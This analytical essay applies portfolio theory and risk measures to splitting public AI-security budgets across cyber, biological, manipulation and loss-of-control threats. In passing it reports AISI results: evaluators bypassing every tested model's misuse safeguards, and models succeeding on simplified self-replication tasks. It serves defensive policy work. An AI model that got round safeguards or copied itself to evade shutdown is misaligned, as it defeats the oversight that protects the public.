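# Dividing a defense budget across AI threats when threats and defenses can fail together

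## The budget problem and the idea of a portfolio

A government or foundation that funds protection against harm from artificial intelligence (AI) has to decide how much to spend on each threat. The main threats are AI-enabled cyberattacks, AI-enabled biological attacks, manipulation of information, and loss of control over AI systems themselves. Two features make this harder than the standard economic problem of dividing a fixed sum among competing uses. The threats share causes, so an advance in AI that helps one attacker break into a hospital's computers may help another design a pathogen. The defenses can also share weaknesses, so a single event can disable several at once. Portfolio theory, the branch of finance that deals with holdings whose returns are linked, is a natural place to start, but it only partly fits defense spending.

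Britain made a division of this kind on October 24, 2026, when the Treasury announced a package of AI spending. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) put the security part at £415 million across four programs. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives the same four amounts, but EconoTimes added up the total itself. Biosecurity gets £165 million, of which £100 million will set up a laboratory (a figure also given in the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026) and £65 million will pay for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures. Four days later the Chancellor, John Healey, presented the Budget, and Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) reported two further security lines, of £40 million and £24 million.

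| Program | Public money | Main threat |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | biological |
| AI Security Institute (additional money) | £120m | several, through testing of AI systems |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | cyber |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | cyber |
| National Agentic Security Unit (Budget) | £40m | loss of control |
| Cyber security of public services (Budget) | £24m | cyber |

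The six lines add up to £479 million, of which biology gets 34 percent and cyber 32 percent. Another 25 percent goes to the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new AI systems. That money can't be assigned to a single threat, because one round of tests on a model can be relevant to hacking, pathogens and loss of control. Countering information manipulation is not the stated purpose of any of the six lines. The shares also depend on whether in-kind support is counted. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, have promised the new laboratory up to £200 million in model credits, model access and technical support. Counting this at face value would raise biology's share to more than half of the total, although the laboratory can't use credits to pay salaries.

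The Treasury justifies the security spending on economic grounds, arguing that AI will bring growth only if infrastructure, public services and businesses can withstand "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats." That is a reason to have a package, but it doesn't explain why biosecurity should get more than twice as much as the vulnerability center. Neither department explained the difference in its announcement.

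The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, faces the same choice with a different list of areas. *Resilience in the age of AI*, by Zaremba, who heads the foundation's AI resilience program, lists four areas for the program: preventing engineered pandemics, securing critical computer systems, making AI models safe, and studying AI's effects on young people. Zaremba put the grants then nearing completion at more than $130 million but did not say how they were split among the areas. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, written earlier by the foundation's chair, Taylor, named only three areas, and cyber was not among them. Zaremba says the chosen areas combine large near-term risks with a chance of immediate impact. This criterion covers how big a risk is and what money can do about it, but not how the areas are linked. This list, too, has no separate area for manipulation of information.

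### Four threats and a defense against each

In an AI-enabled cyberattack, the attacker uses AI to find and exploit software flaws faster or with less skill than before. One defense is to use AI to find the flaws first. Two British pilot programs that did this helped identify and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities across government systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

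An AI-enabled biological attack is the deliberate release of a pathogen by someone who needed AI's help to make or spread it. Early detection, which is among the British laboratory's first jobs, gives health services time to respond before an outbreak grows.

Manipulation of information means using AI to deceive or sway large numbers of people, for instance with fabricated recordings or thousands of fake commentators who adapt to each reader. One defense is a camera that digitally signs every photograph, so a newsroom can check whether anyone has altered the file.

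Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways people cannot stop or correct. Britain's new agentic security unit is a defense against this. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and the unit's job is to detect and respond to agents that operate outside their intended controls.

### Markowitz's idea

Most investors spread their money across assets, and the economist Harry Markowitz's 1952 article "Portfolio Selection," in the *Journal of Finance*, explained why they are right to. An investor who cares only about expected return should put everything into the asset with the highest expected return. Most investors also care how far the actual return may differ from what they expect, and for a mix of assets this depends heavily on how their returns move together. In the article's example, reprinted in McGraw Hill's *Economics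 (McConnell) AP Edition, 19th Edition*, a portfolio of sixty railway securities is less well diversified than one of the same size that also holds utilities, mines and manufacturers, because firms in the same industry tend to do badly at the same time.

The measure of risk here is variance, the average squared distance of a return from its expected value. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the return itself. In LINDO's *Markowitz Portfolio Selection Model*, a guide from a maker of optimization software, the variance of a portfolio is a sum over every pair of assets: the fraction of the money in one, times the fraction in the other, times the covariance of the two. Gundersen (2021), in *Portfolio Theory*, rewrites each covariance as the correlation between the two assets times both of their standard deviations. With only two assets, the sum has one term for each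 asset paired with itself and two identical terms for the assets paired with each other:

σ² = w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + 2w₁w₂ρσ₁σ₂

The w's are the fractions of the money in each asset, σ₁ and σ₂ are the assets' standard deviations, and ρ is their correlation. The correlation ranges from −1 (the assets always move in opposite directions) through 0 (no tendency either way) to 1 (they always move together).

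Suppose two assets each have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and half the money goes into each. The first two terms of the variance are then 0.25 × 400 = 100 each. If the correlation is 0, the last term is zero, so the variance is 200 and the standard deviation of the mix is 14.1 points. A correlation of 0.5 adds 100 to the variance and raises the standard deviation to 17.3 points. At a correlation of 1, the standard deviation is 20 points, the same as for either asset alone, so splitting the money does not reduce the risk.

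Buying more assets of the same kind reduces risk only up to a limit if they are positively correlated. For N such assets in equal amounts, with the same correlation between every pair, the variance is σ²[1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ]. Sixty of them with a correlation of 0.5 have a standard deviation of 14.3 points, slightly more than two uncorrelated ones. However many the investor adds, the variance stays above ρσ². Markowitz (1976), in *Markowitz Revisited*, describes a "law of the average covariance," under which the tendency of holdings to move together limits diversification.

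Even in Markowitz's own setting, a higher correlation doesn't automatically mean that an investor should spread the money more, and it can be a reason to hold only one asset. Suppose one asset has a standard deviation of 10 points and another has 20. When they are uncorrelated, the least risky mix puts 20 percent of the money into the second asset and has a standard deviation of 8.9 points, lower than that of the first asset alone. That 20 percent shrinks as the correlation rises, and it reaches zero at a correlation of 0.5. At or above that level, an investor who wants the lowest variance and cannot bet against an asset should hold only the first.

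### Where the analogy with investing breaks

The formula assumes that an asset's return per pound is the same however much of it the investor buys. This is close to true for a small investor in a large market. But the first money spent on a defense usually goes to the easiest and most useful work, and later money achieves less.

This gives a defender a reason to spread spending even when threats are uncorrelated. Suppose two unrelated threats each carry an expected loss of 100, and each £10 million spent on a threat halves its remaining expected loss. Spending £20 million on one threat leaves a total expected loss of 25 + 100 = 125, while spending £10 million on each leaves 50 + 50 = 100. A defense's marginal return is how much the next unit of money spent on it reduces the objective, which is the quantity the budget is meant to minimize (expected loss, in this example). In general, as long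 as marginal returns fall smoothly, money should move from the defense with the lower marginal return to the one with the higher until the two returns are equal.

Returns don't always fall smoothly, though. A tenth of the laboratory's £100 million would not buy a tenth of its protection if it paid for too few staff and too little equipment to detect anything. Thresholds like this favor concentrating the budget. Marginal returns also depend on what others spend. In cyber defense, for example, Zaremba reasons that large companies can pay to secure their own systems, so the foundation expects to put significant resources into important organizations that have less money.

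Defenses cannot be traded, either. An investor who learns something new can sell the next day. Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that the AI Security Institute had over a hundred technical experts. A minister who came to think that vaccines mattered more could not exchange those experts for vaccine developers overnight. Without a market, risks are also harder to estimate. Investors commonly estimate standard deviations and correlations from past returns, but defenses have no price history, and the worst threats have left no record of losses from which to calculate a correlation.

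Attackers also react to defenses and may shift toward whatever remains weak, whereas buying railway shares doesn't make railways more likely to fail. And while a good year for mining shares can make up for a bad year for railway shares, a year without a major cyberattack does not make up for a pandemic. This makes variance, which treats good and bad surprises alike, a doubtful objective for a defense budget, even where someone can calculate it.

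### Linked threats and linked failures

Markowitz's question about how the parts of a portfolio move together becomes two questions for a defense budget, because a threat and the defense against it are separate things, unlike an investor's single asset. We have to ask how threats are linked to each other and also how defenses are linked to each other.

Threat correlation is the tendency of different threats to arise in the same circumstances. Zaremba describes a plausible source of it: AI tools that speed up biological research could make harmful pathogens easier to create, and AI's ability to write code could endanger critical infrastructure. If general progress in AI brings both abilities at about the same time, biological and cyber risk will tend to be high together, regardless of defense spending.

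Failure correlation is the tendency of different defenses to fail in the same circumstances. The British laboratory will get OpenAI's models through Rosalind Biodefense, a program described in OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI commits $1 billion to subsidized access to its cyber models, along with training and support, for people who protect essential services around the world. If OpenAI found a serious flaw and suspended access to all its models for a week, the laboratory's biologists and a hospital that relies on Daybreak to find weaknesses in its network would lose those tools on the same day, even without an attack. The laboratory would be partly covered because Anthropic has promised it models too. Indoor air cleaning, which Zaremba also lists among the defenses against pathogens, would keep working.

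A small calculation shows how the two correlations combine. Suppose each of two threats has a 10 percent chance of materializing over some period, and the defense against each has a 20 percent chance of failing. The table gives the chance that both threats materialize and get through, where "together" means that either both events happen or neither does.

| | Defenses fail independently | Defenses fail together |
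|---|---|---|
| Threats materialize independently | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| Threats materialize together | 0.4% | 2% |

Someone who buys defenses has little influence over which row applies, because that depends mostly on how AI develops. The buyer has more influence over the column, and can pay for a second supplier or for a detection method that needs no AI model. Separating the defenses this way lowers the chance of a double disaster by 0.16 percentage points if the threats are independent, and by 1.6 points if the threats come together.

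## Choosing what the budget should minimize

Whether a funder should pay to separate its defenses depends on its objective, and under one common objective the separation is worth nothing.

A funder could minimize expected loss, the average loss over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. It could minimize the chance of any terminal catastrophe, one so severe that averting the others no longer helps once it happens. Or it could minimize conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst few percent of outcomes.

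Suppose two threats each have a 10 percent chance of causing a loss of 100. If they are independent, both strike 1 percent of the time, exactly one strikes 18 percent of the time, and neither strikes 81 percent of the time. If they always coincide, both strike 10 percent of the time and neither strikes 90 percent of the time.

| | Threats independent | Threats always coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 20 | 20 |
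| Chance that at least one strikes | 19% | 10% |
| Average of the worst 5% of outcomes | 120 | 200 |

The second row is the relevant objective if each threat would be terminal. Correlation doesn't affect the first row, improves the second and worsens the third, so a funder has to choose an objective before it can tell whether correlation is harmful.

### Expected loss

The first row is an instance of a general result. Let p and q be the probabilities of the two threats, and l and g the losses they cause. Courbage, Loubergé and Peter (2017), in *Optimal Prevention for Multiple Risks*, write the chance that both strike as kpq, where k is 1 for independent threats and higher for threats that tend to come together. The first threat then strikes alone with probability p(1 − kq) and the second with probability q(1 − kp), so the expected loss is

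p(1 − kq)l + q(1 − kp)g + kpq(l + g)

= pl + qg

The terms with k cancel because when the threats strike together more often, each strikes alone less often, and the two changes offset exactly. The proof needs two assumptions. First, losses add, so the loss from a double disaster is exactly l + g. Second, each defense works equally well whether or not the other threat strikes, so spending on one threat lowers p or l and changes nothing else.

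Under these assumptions, a funder gains nothing by separating its defenses. In the previous section's example of defenses that can fail together, each threat has a 2 percent chance of getting through no matter how the threats and failures are linked. The OpenAI Foundation's criterion would also be complete, even though it leaves out links between areas, because those links wouldn't affect the best budget.

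Someone who minimizes expected loss still spreads money across threats, because each additional dollar spent on the same threat prevents less loss. *Optimizing Resource Allocation to Mitigate the Risk of Disruptive Events* (Akbari and MacKenzie, 2025) presents a model of this kind for the state of Iowa, with 16 hazards and 52 candidate projects. The model multiplies each hazard's probability by its consequences in dollars and sums the results, with no term for hazards that occur together. In most cases, a top-graded project cuts the consequences of the hazards it covers by 20 percent, so a second project covering the same hazards cuts only 20 percent of what remains.

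With no projects, the expected loss is $7.62 billion. Each dollar of the first $900,000 reduces it by about $2,900. A budget of $5 million reduces it to $4.54 billion, $10 million to $4.50 billion, and $60 million to $4.46 billion. Between $10 million and $60 million, each added dollar reduces the loss by only about 80 cents. These amounts depend on a conversion of the state's letter grades into percentages that Akbari and MacKenzie describe as arbitrary, but three other conversions only slightly changed which projects were chosen.

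The budget depends heavily on what the model counts as a loss. With the model's inputs, human disease accounts for almost nine-tenths of the expected loss. The only cyberattack damage included is 4,749 customers losing power, a loss of about $10 million with an annual probability of about 2 percent. The expected annual loss is therefore roughly $200,000, so a project that stopped only cyberattacks would have little chance of being funded. An analyst who also counted closed hospitals would get a different figure without changing the objective.

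The assumption that losses add up can fail too. If a cyberattack shuts down hospital computers during an outbreak, more people may die than the two events would have killed separately. If this extra loss is e, the expected loss becomes pl + qg + kpqe, which again depends on k. In *Managing a Portfolio of Risks*, Keisler and Linkov criticize the usual risk management methods for treating each source of risk alone or simply adding the risks together. For a funder that minimizes expected loss, that criticism matters only so far as one disaster makes another worse or weakens the defense against it.

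### The chance of any terminal catastrophe

The chance that at least one of two threats strikes is p + q − kpq, which falls as k rises. If either catastrophe would destroy everything the funder cares about, a second one does no further damage, so it is better for both to happen in the same possible future than in two different ones. The value of averting one catastrophe therefore also depends on whether another would have happened anyway.

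The drawback of this objective is that it counts only terminal catastrophes. Preventing an attack that would close a country's hospitals for a month has no value under it, unless the attack would also make a terminal catastrophe more likely. The same is true of preventing most manipulation of information. This objective might suit a foundation concerned only with human extinction, but a finance ministry is also responsible for the hospitals.

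### The average of the worst outcomes

*Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) defines conditional value at risk as the average of the losses beyond the value at risk. If the analyst picks a level of 95 percent, for example, the value at risk is the smallest amount that the loss has at least a 95 percent chance of not exceeding.

Value at risk is a poor objective by itself. A threat with a 4 percent chance of causing a loss of 100 has a value at risk of zero at the 95 percent level, because 96 percent of the time it causes no loss. Two such threats, if independent, have a 7.8 percent chance of causing at least one loss, so their combined value at risk is 100, which a department would miss if it checked each threat separately.

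For the two threats in the table, the worst 5 percent of outcomes are the 1 percent in which both strike and 4 percentage points of the 18 percent in which only one does. Their average loss is (1 × 200 + 4 × 100)/5 = 120. The 1999 definition covered only losses that vary smoothly, not cases like this one, where many outcomes share the same loss and the cutoff falls among them. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the definition to such cases.

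The 1999 paper also contains a formula that makes the measure practical. For any trial amount a, work out

a + (average excess of the loss over a, counting smaller losses as zero excess)/(1 − level)

The conditional value at risk is the lowest value over all choices of a. In the example, the best choice is a = 100, which gives 100 + (0.01 × 100)/0.05 = 120. An analyst can simulate thousands of scenarios and use a standard optimization program to search for the budget and a at the same time. But the method treats the scenario probabilities as fixed, so it suits defenses that reduce the damage, such as a vaccine stockpile, better than defenses that make an attack less likely.

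The funder also has to choose the level. Rockafellar and Uryasev give 90, 95 and 99 percent as the usual ones. At 90 percent, the figures in the example are 110 for independent threats and 200 for threats that coincide. At 99 percent, both figures are 200, because both disasters occur throughout the worst 1 percent of outcomes in either case. A funder that used only the 99 percent level would see no difference between the two cases.

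In finance, the choice between these measures and Markowitz's variance may not matter. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that minimizing any of the three leads to the same portfolio if losses follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and the investor requires a given expected return. Losses from rare disasters don't follow a bell curve. In the example, nothing happens 81 percent of the time, and when losses are heavy-tailed, a few extreme outcomes can dominate the average. Uberti (2026) also points out in *Measuring the risk or reducing it, that is the question* that risk measures assume we know both the possible events and their probabilities. This assumption is most doubtful for the rarest and worst events, whichever measure we use.

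### What risk aversion does to the budget

A risk-averse funder prefers a certain loss to a gamble with the same expected loss. One way to act on that preference is to minimize conditional value at risk. Another, which economists use more often, is to treat each further loss as more painful than the one before. Courbage and colleagues do this in a model where a planner chooses how much to spend on preventing each of two losses. The second loss hurts more if the first has already happened, because the planner is then poorer. Their dependence measure k affects the decision only through this difference. For a risk-neutral planner the difference is zero, so k drops out, as it did above.

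For the risk-averse planner, they find, greater dependence raises total spending on prevention, as long as each additional dollar cuts a threat's probability by no larger a percentage than the last. Greater dependence favors the more efficient defense, the one that achieves the larger percentage cut per dollar, and spending on the other may fall. This planner would also pay to make the threats less dependent.

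Their planner can take extra money from other uses. A fixed budget doesn't allow that, but correlation can still change how the budget should be divided. Suppose each of two disasters would cause a loss of 100, and £10 million can cut either the chance of the first from 10 to 8 percent or the chance of the second from 2 to 1 percent. The first option reduces the expected loss by 2 and the second by 1. Now suppose the funder treats both disasters happening together as a loss of 400 instead of 200, and each defense cuts the chance of a double disaster in the same proportion as the chance of its own threat.

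| Reduction in loss, as the funder weighs it | Threats independent | Second threat arises only with the first |
|---|---|---|
| Spend on the first threat | 2.08 | 2.8 |
| Spend on the second threat | 1.2 | 3.0 |

If the threats are independent, the chance of both disasters happening is so small (0.2 percent) that giving that outcome extra weight hardly matters. If the second threat arises only alongside the first, the chance of both is 2 percent. Spending on the second threat halves that chance, while spending on the first cuts it by a fifth, so correlation here should move money to the second threat rather than toward an even split.

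### Why a ranked list can pick the wrong projects

Many agencies score each hazard or project and fund the list from the top until the money runs out, without optimizing anything. *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) argues that this fails to maximize the benefit when projects have uncertain, correlated effects. Its examples include systems for rating terrorism risk and the vulnerabilities of information systems, which are closely related to the problem here.

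Suppose a funder can afford two of three equally expensive projects. Projects A and B rely on the same AI model to spot attacks, and the model has an even chance of working. If it works, each project saves 100 lives; otherwise, neither saves any. Project C uses an unrelated method that also has an even chance of working and would save 90 lives if it did. The average number of lives saved is 50 for A, 50 for B and 45 for C, so a funder who ranks projects by their averages would choose A and B, with a 50 percent chance of saving nobody. Funding A and C would save 95 lives on average instead of 100, but the chance of saving nobody would fall to 25 percent.

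Better scores can't fix this problem. A and B are identical when considered separately, so they must get the same score, and C must rank above both or below both. If C ranks below them, the funder buys A and B. If C ranks above them, a funder with money for only one project buys C, although A is better. The value of B depends on whether the funder has already bought A, so no single score for B can be right in both cases.

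Cox's remedy is to compare whole sets of projects, as portfolio methods do. Three projects form only three pairs, but Iowa's 52 projects can be combined in more than four quadrillion ways, so Akbari and MacKenzie needed an optimization program. In *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, Rozell (2015) also objects to rankings but makes a more modest recommendation, which is to combine simple quantitative models with managers' review and judgment.

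The objection from correlation is weaker for a funder that minimizes expected loss. If the projects cost the same and the lives they save can be added together, A and B are the best pair for that funder, and the ranked list identifies them. So whether Cox's criticism applies to a public agency depends partly on whether the agency should be risk-averse.

### Should a public body be risk-averse?

Akbari and MacKenzie take a risk-neutral approach, valuing each death at $11.6 million whether a disaster kills one person or thousands. Bank regulation is more cautious. Uberti notes that the Basel III rules prescribe conditional value at risk for calculating how much capital banks must hold against their investments.

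The best argument for neutrality starts from the individual citizen. Suppose a country of a million people must choose between two policies. The first carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that kills 100,000 people. Under the second, 110 people are certain to die, but nobody can tell in advance who they will be. Each citizen's risk of death is 1 in 10,000 under the first policy and 1.1 in 10,000 under the second. A government that chose the second because it dreaded the disaster would make every citizen less safe, and it is hard to see how it could justify that to any of them.

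The usual reply is that 100,000 deaths at once do more harm than 100,000 separate ones, because hospitals collapse and the survivors lose the doctors and engineers they depend on. This is true, so the loss figures should include those harms, as with the extra loss e above. A neutral planner then takes them into account too.

A better case for risk aversion is that some losses leave no chance to recover. Minimizing expected loss is sensible for a ministry that funds thousands of road-safety schemes, because good and bad luck tend to even out over many similar gambles. The end of civilization would leave no later gambles to offset it. A risk-neutral planner who counts only the roughly 8 billion people now alive has to treat the certain loss of a million lives as equal to a 1-in-8,000 chance of losing everyone, and many people would find the second much worse. The planner can respond by counting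 future generations too, but then a guess about how many people will ever live may determine the budget.

The argument from each citizen's risk seems stronger to me for disasters that a country can recover from, but the case for caution is much harder to dismiss for terminal catastrophes.

A funder can draw up a budget without settling the dispute. It can include the knock-on harms in its loss figures, then find one budget that minimizes expected loss and another that minimizes the average loss across the worst 5 percent of outcomes. If the two budgets are close, the dispute matters little in practice. If they are far apart, the funder can calculate how much higher expected loss would be under the more cautious budget, and its ministers or trustees can decide whether the added protection justifies the increase.

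## Estimating how far general AI progress drives the threats together

The examples so far treated threats as either independent or certain to coincide. Real threats fall somewhere in between, and a funder who worries about double disasters needs to know roughly where. The main reason to expect AI threats to coincide, as Zaremba's examples suggest, is that general AI capability may be a common driver that raises several threats at once.

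General AI progress drives the threats together only if AI models' abilities improve together and real-world harm increases as those abilities do. Researchers have plenty of data on abilities and very little on harm.

### What benchmark scores have in common

A benchmark is a standard test for AI models. To see whether abilities are correlated across models, a researcher can make a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and calculate how much of the variation in scores a single number per model could account for.

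Principal component analysis does this by putting all the benchmarks on the same scale and then finding the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. Statisticians call this sum the first principal component. If N benchmarks all have the same correlation r with each other, and r is not negative, the first component's share of the total variance is

[1 + (N − 1)r]/N

Twelve unrelated benchmarks would give a share of about 8 percent, twelve with a correlation of 0.5 would give 54 percent, and twelve that measured exactly the same thing would give 100 percent.

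Factor analysis is similar, but it first splits each benchmark's scores into a part shared with other benchmarks and a part specific to that benchmark, which includes noise. It then models only the shared part, using a few hidden variables called factors. A benchmark's loading on a factor measures how strongly its scores move with that factor.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) applied both methods to a public leaderboard as it stood on July 6, 2026, with 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a single model at one reasoning setting. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. The first component accounted for 79.4 percent of the variance. Zhu also compared the scores with random data of the same shape, and only one factor was stronger than expected from noise. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the leading one accounted for 74.5 percent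 of the shared variance.

Much of this pattern reflects the passage of time. Release date accounts for about half of the variation in the leading factor (R² = 0.505). When Zhu removed the variation that release date could predict in each benchmark, the leading factor's share fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. The size of that fall is very uncertain (the 95 percent interval runs from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 5). But one factor still stood out after the adjustment, so even among models of the same age, those that do better on one benchmark tend to do better on others.

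Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found much the same using rank correlations, which compare only how two benchmarks rank the models. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as math or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. The last figure is more relevant here, since hacking and biology are different fields. Epoch AI warns that some pairs of benchmarks have only a few models in common, and that comparing models released years apart inflates the correlation, because a recent model beats a very old one on almost any test.

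Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible reasons why abilities go together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all kinds of tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look about the same in both worlds. But Epoch AI also found a weak second component, on which Anthropic's Claude models scored highest. Models that scored high on it were good at carrying out tasks as agents but worse at vision and advanced math. Since Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, Epoch AI counts this as slight evidence for the contingent world.

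The distinction matters for defense because a developer in a contingent world could leave dangerous biology out of a model's training and still make it better at coding. The link between cyber and biological threats would then depend partly on developers' choices. In a deep world, leaving out the biology would do less to weaken that link.

There is also some evidence that the link is weakening. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analyzed four benchmarks separately for models from different periods. The first component explained 92 percent of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 percent among those released from September 2024 onward, when models specialized in step-by-step reasoning arrived. The average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.90 to 0.43. However, the last period includes only four models, so adding one could change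 the result considerably. Krakauer also notes that a benchmark becomes uninformative once the best models approach its maximum score, because their scores no longer differ much.

Zhu's newer and larger sample still shows one dominant factor, but it mixes models of different ages, which tends to raise correlations. Both findings could be right if abilities rise together over several years while models of the same generation become more specialized. The long-run pattern matters more for a budget meant to last several years.

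### Do the dangerous abilities rise together?

None of Zhu's 12 benchmarks tests hacking, hazardous biology or persuasion. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for such abilities directly. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, brings together two years of results from more than 30 models.

| Threat | Measure | Earlier result | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Success on apprentice-level hacking tasks | under 9% (late 2023) | 50% |
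| Biological | Score on biology questions, relative to experts with PhDs | 40% below (2022) | 60% above |
| Loss of control | Success on simplified self-replication tasks | under 5% (early 2023) | over 60% |

Self-replication means an AI system copying itself onto other computers, which would make it harder to shut down. AISI thought the models it tested were unlikely to manage this in real conditions.

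All three abilities rose steeply over the same few years. That fits a common driver but doesn't establish one, because any two quantities that grow over the same period will look correlated. The evidence for a common driver would be stronger if the abilities also sped up and slowed down together.

AI progress in hacking has sped up. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two models released since then, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded the faster trend. Progress on general software tasks has been about as fast, with a doubling time of 4.2 months in data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates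 AI models, but hacking and programming are closely related skills. The biology results compare models' scores with experts' scores and give no doubling time, so they don't show whether AI progress in biology sped up as well.

Of the threats, persuasion is the least closely tied to general AI progress. Experiments that AISI published in *Science* in 2025, with 76,977 participants, measured how far conversations with 19 AI models shifted people's views on political issues. Models trained with more computing power were more persuasive, but prompting and post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text, mattered more. Post-training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and prompting a model with a strategy made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. With the right post-training, a small open model could rival a much larger one.

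Manipulation could therefore become more dangerous without any advance in general capability, if someone retrains an existing model. Slower general progress would also do less to prevent it. However, the experiments measured changes of opinion after a conversation, not whether a campaign could deceive a country. In a separate experiment, AISI found that researching political issues with AI had almost the same effect on people's political knowledge as searching the internet.

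### Why harm may not follow ability

Even if hacking and biology scores were perfectly correlated across models, cyberattacks and biological attacks would not have to strike in the same years. The correlation only means that a model which is good at one is also good at the other. To cause harm, someone must also intend it, have the necessary materials and get access to the model. (Loss of control is different, because it needs no human attacker.)

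Intent and materials are common in cybercrime, since criminals already make money from hacking and need little more than a computer. Harm can therefore follow soon after a new ability appears. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that November 2026 had more AI-assisted cyberattacks than the previous six months combined.

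A biological attack requires a pathogen, equipment, practical skill and a person who wants to cause an epidemic. AI mainly reduces the skill needed. In one of AISI's studies, people without expertise wrote step-by-step plans for recovering a virus, and the odds that a plan was feasible were 4.7 times as high for those using the best AI models as for those using only the internet. But AI does not provide the equipment or the motive. A jump in general capability might raise cyber losses within months and biological losses only years later, if at all. Over a two- or three-year budget, cyber and biological losses would then look less correlated than the AI abilities behind them.

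Test conditions can also make an ability look more dangerous than it would be in practice. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reported that the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. But the network had no security staff to respond, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, which an ordinary customer cannot do.

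The way people access AI models can make threats more or less likely to grow together. Companies that keep closed models on their own servers can block dangerous requests, and they have put the most effort into blocking biological ones. AISI bypassed the safeguards of every system it tested. Bypassing those against biological misuse took an expert 10 minutes on one model, but more than 7 hours on another released six months later. Safeguards against other kinds of misuse were often much easier to bypass. As long as the most dangerous abilities exist only in closed models, safeguards hold back biological attacks more than cyberattacks, so the two are less likely to surge together.

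Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, remove that difference. Users can strip out the safeguards cheaply, and the developer can no longer monitor how the model is used or withdraw it. A single release can give criminals, would-be terrorists and propagandists unrestricted access to the same model on the same day.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The most capable open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in June. AISI tested only cyber abilities and cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall capability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December, which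 suggests a general lag of about half a year. In August, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai said it would delay releasing its next model's weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

### A one-factor model of the threats

A simple model can turn these considerations into probabilities. Give each threat a hidden pressure X, and suppose the threat materializes if X rises above some threshold. The pressure comes partly from general capability C and partly from everything specific to that threat, E:

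X = λC + √(1 − λ²)E

Here λ is the threat's loading on capability, between 0 and 1. C and E are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The square root keeps the standard deviation of X at 1. If each threat has its own independent E, the correlation between two threats' pressures is the product of their loadings.

For a threat with a 10 percent chance of materializing, the threshold is 1.28, because a draw from a standard bell curve exceeds 1.28 one-tenth of the time. Suppose two such threats each have a loading of 0.71, so their pressures have a correlation of 0.5. If capability is exactly as expected (C = 0), each threat has a 3.5 percent chance of materializing. The chance rises to 21 percent if capability is one standard deviation above expectations, and to 57 percent if it is two.

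Once C is fixed, only the independent parts remain, so the chance that both threats materialize is the product of their separate chances. That product is 0.1 percent at C = 0, 4.3 percent at C = 1 and 33 percent at C = 2. Averaging over all values of C gives 3.2 percent, compared with 1 percent for independent threats. The table shows the same calculation for other correlations, assuming each threat causes a loss of 100.

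| Correlation of pressures | Both strike | At least one strikes | Average of the worst 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 19.0% | 120 |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 18.1% | 139 |
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 16.8% | 165 |
| 0.75 | 5.1% | 14.9% | 200 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 200 |

At a correlation of 0.5, if one threat strikes, the other has a 32 percent chance of striking too. That correlation triples the chance that both strike compared with independent threats, and it moves the average of the worst outcomes more than halfway from the independent case to the fully dependent one. These figures rely on the bell curve, which can understate how often much rarer events coincide.

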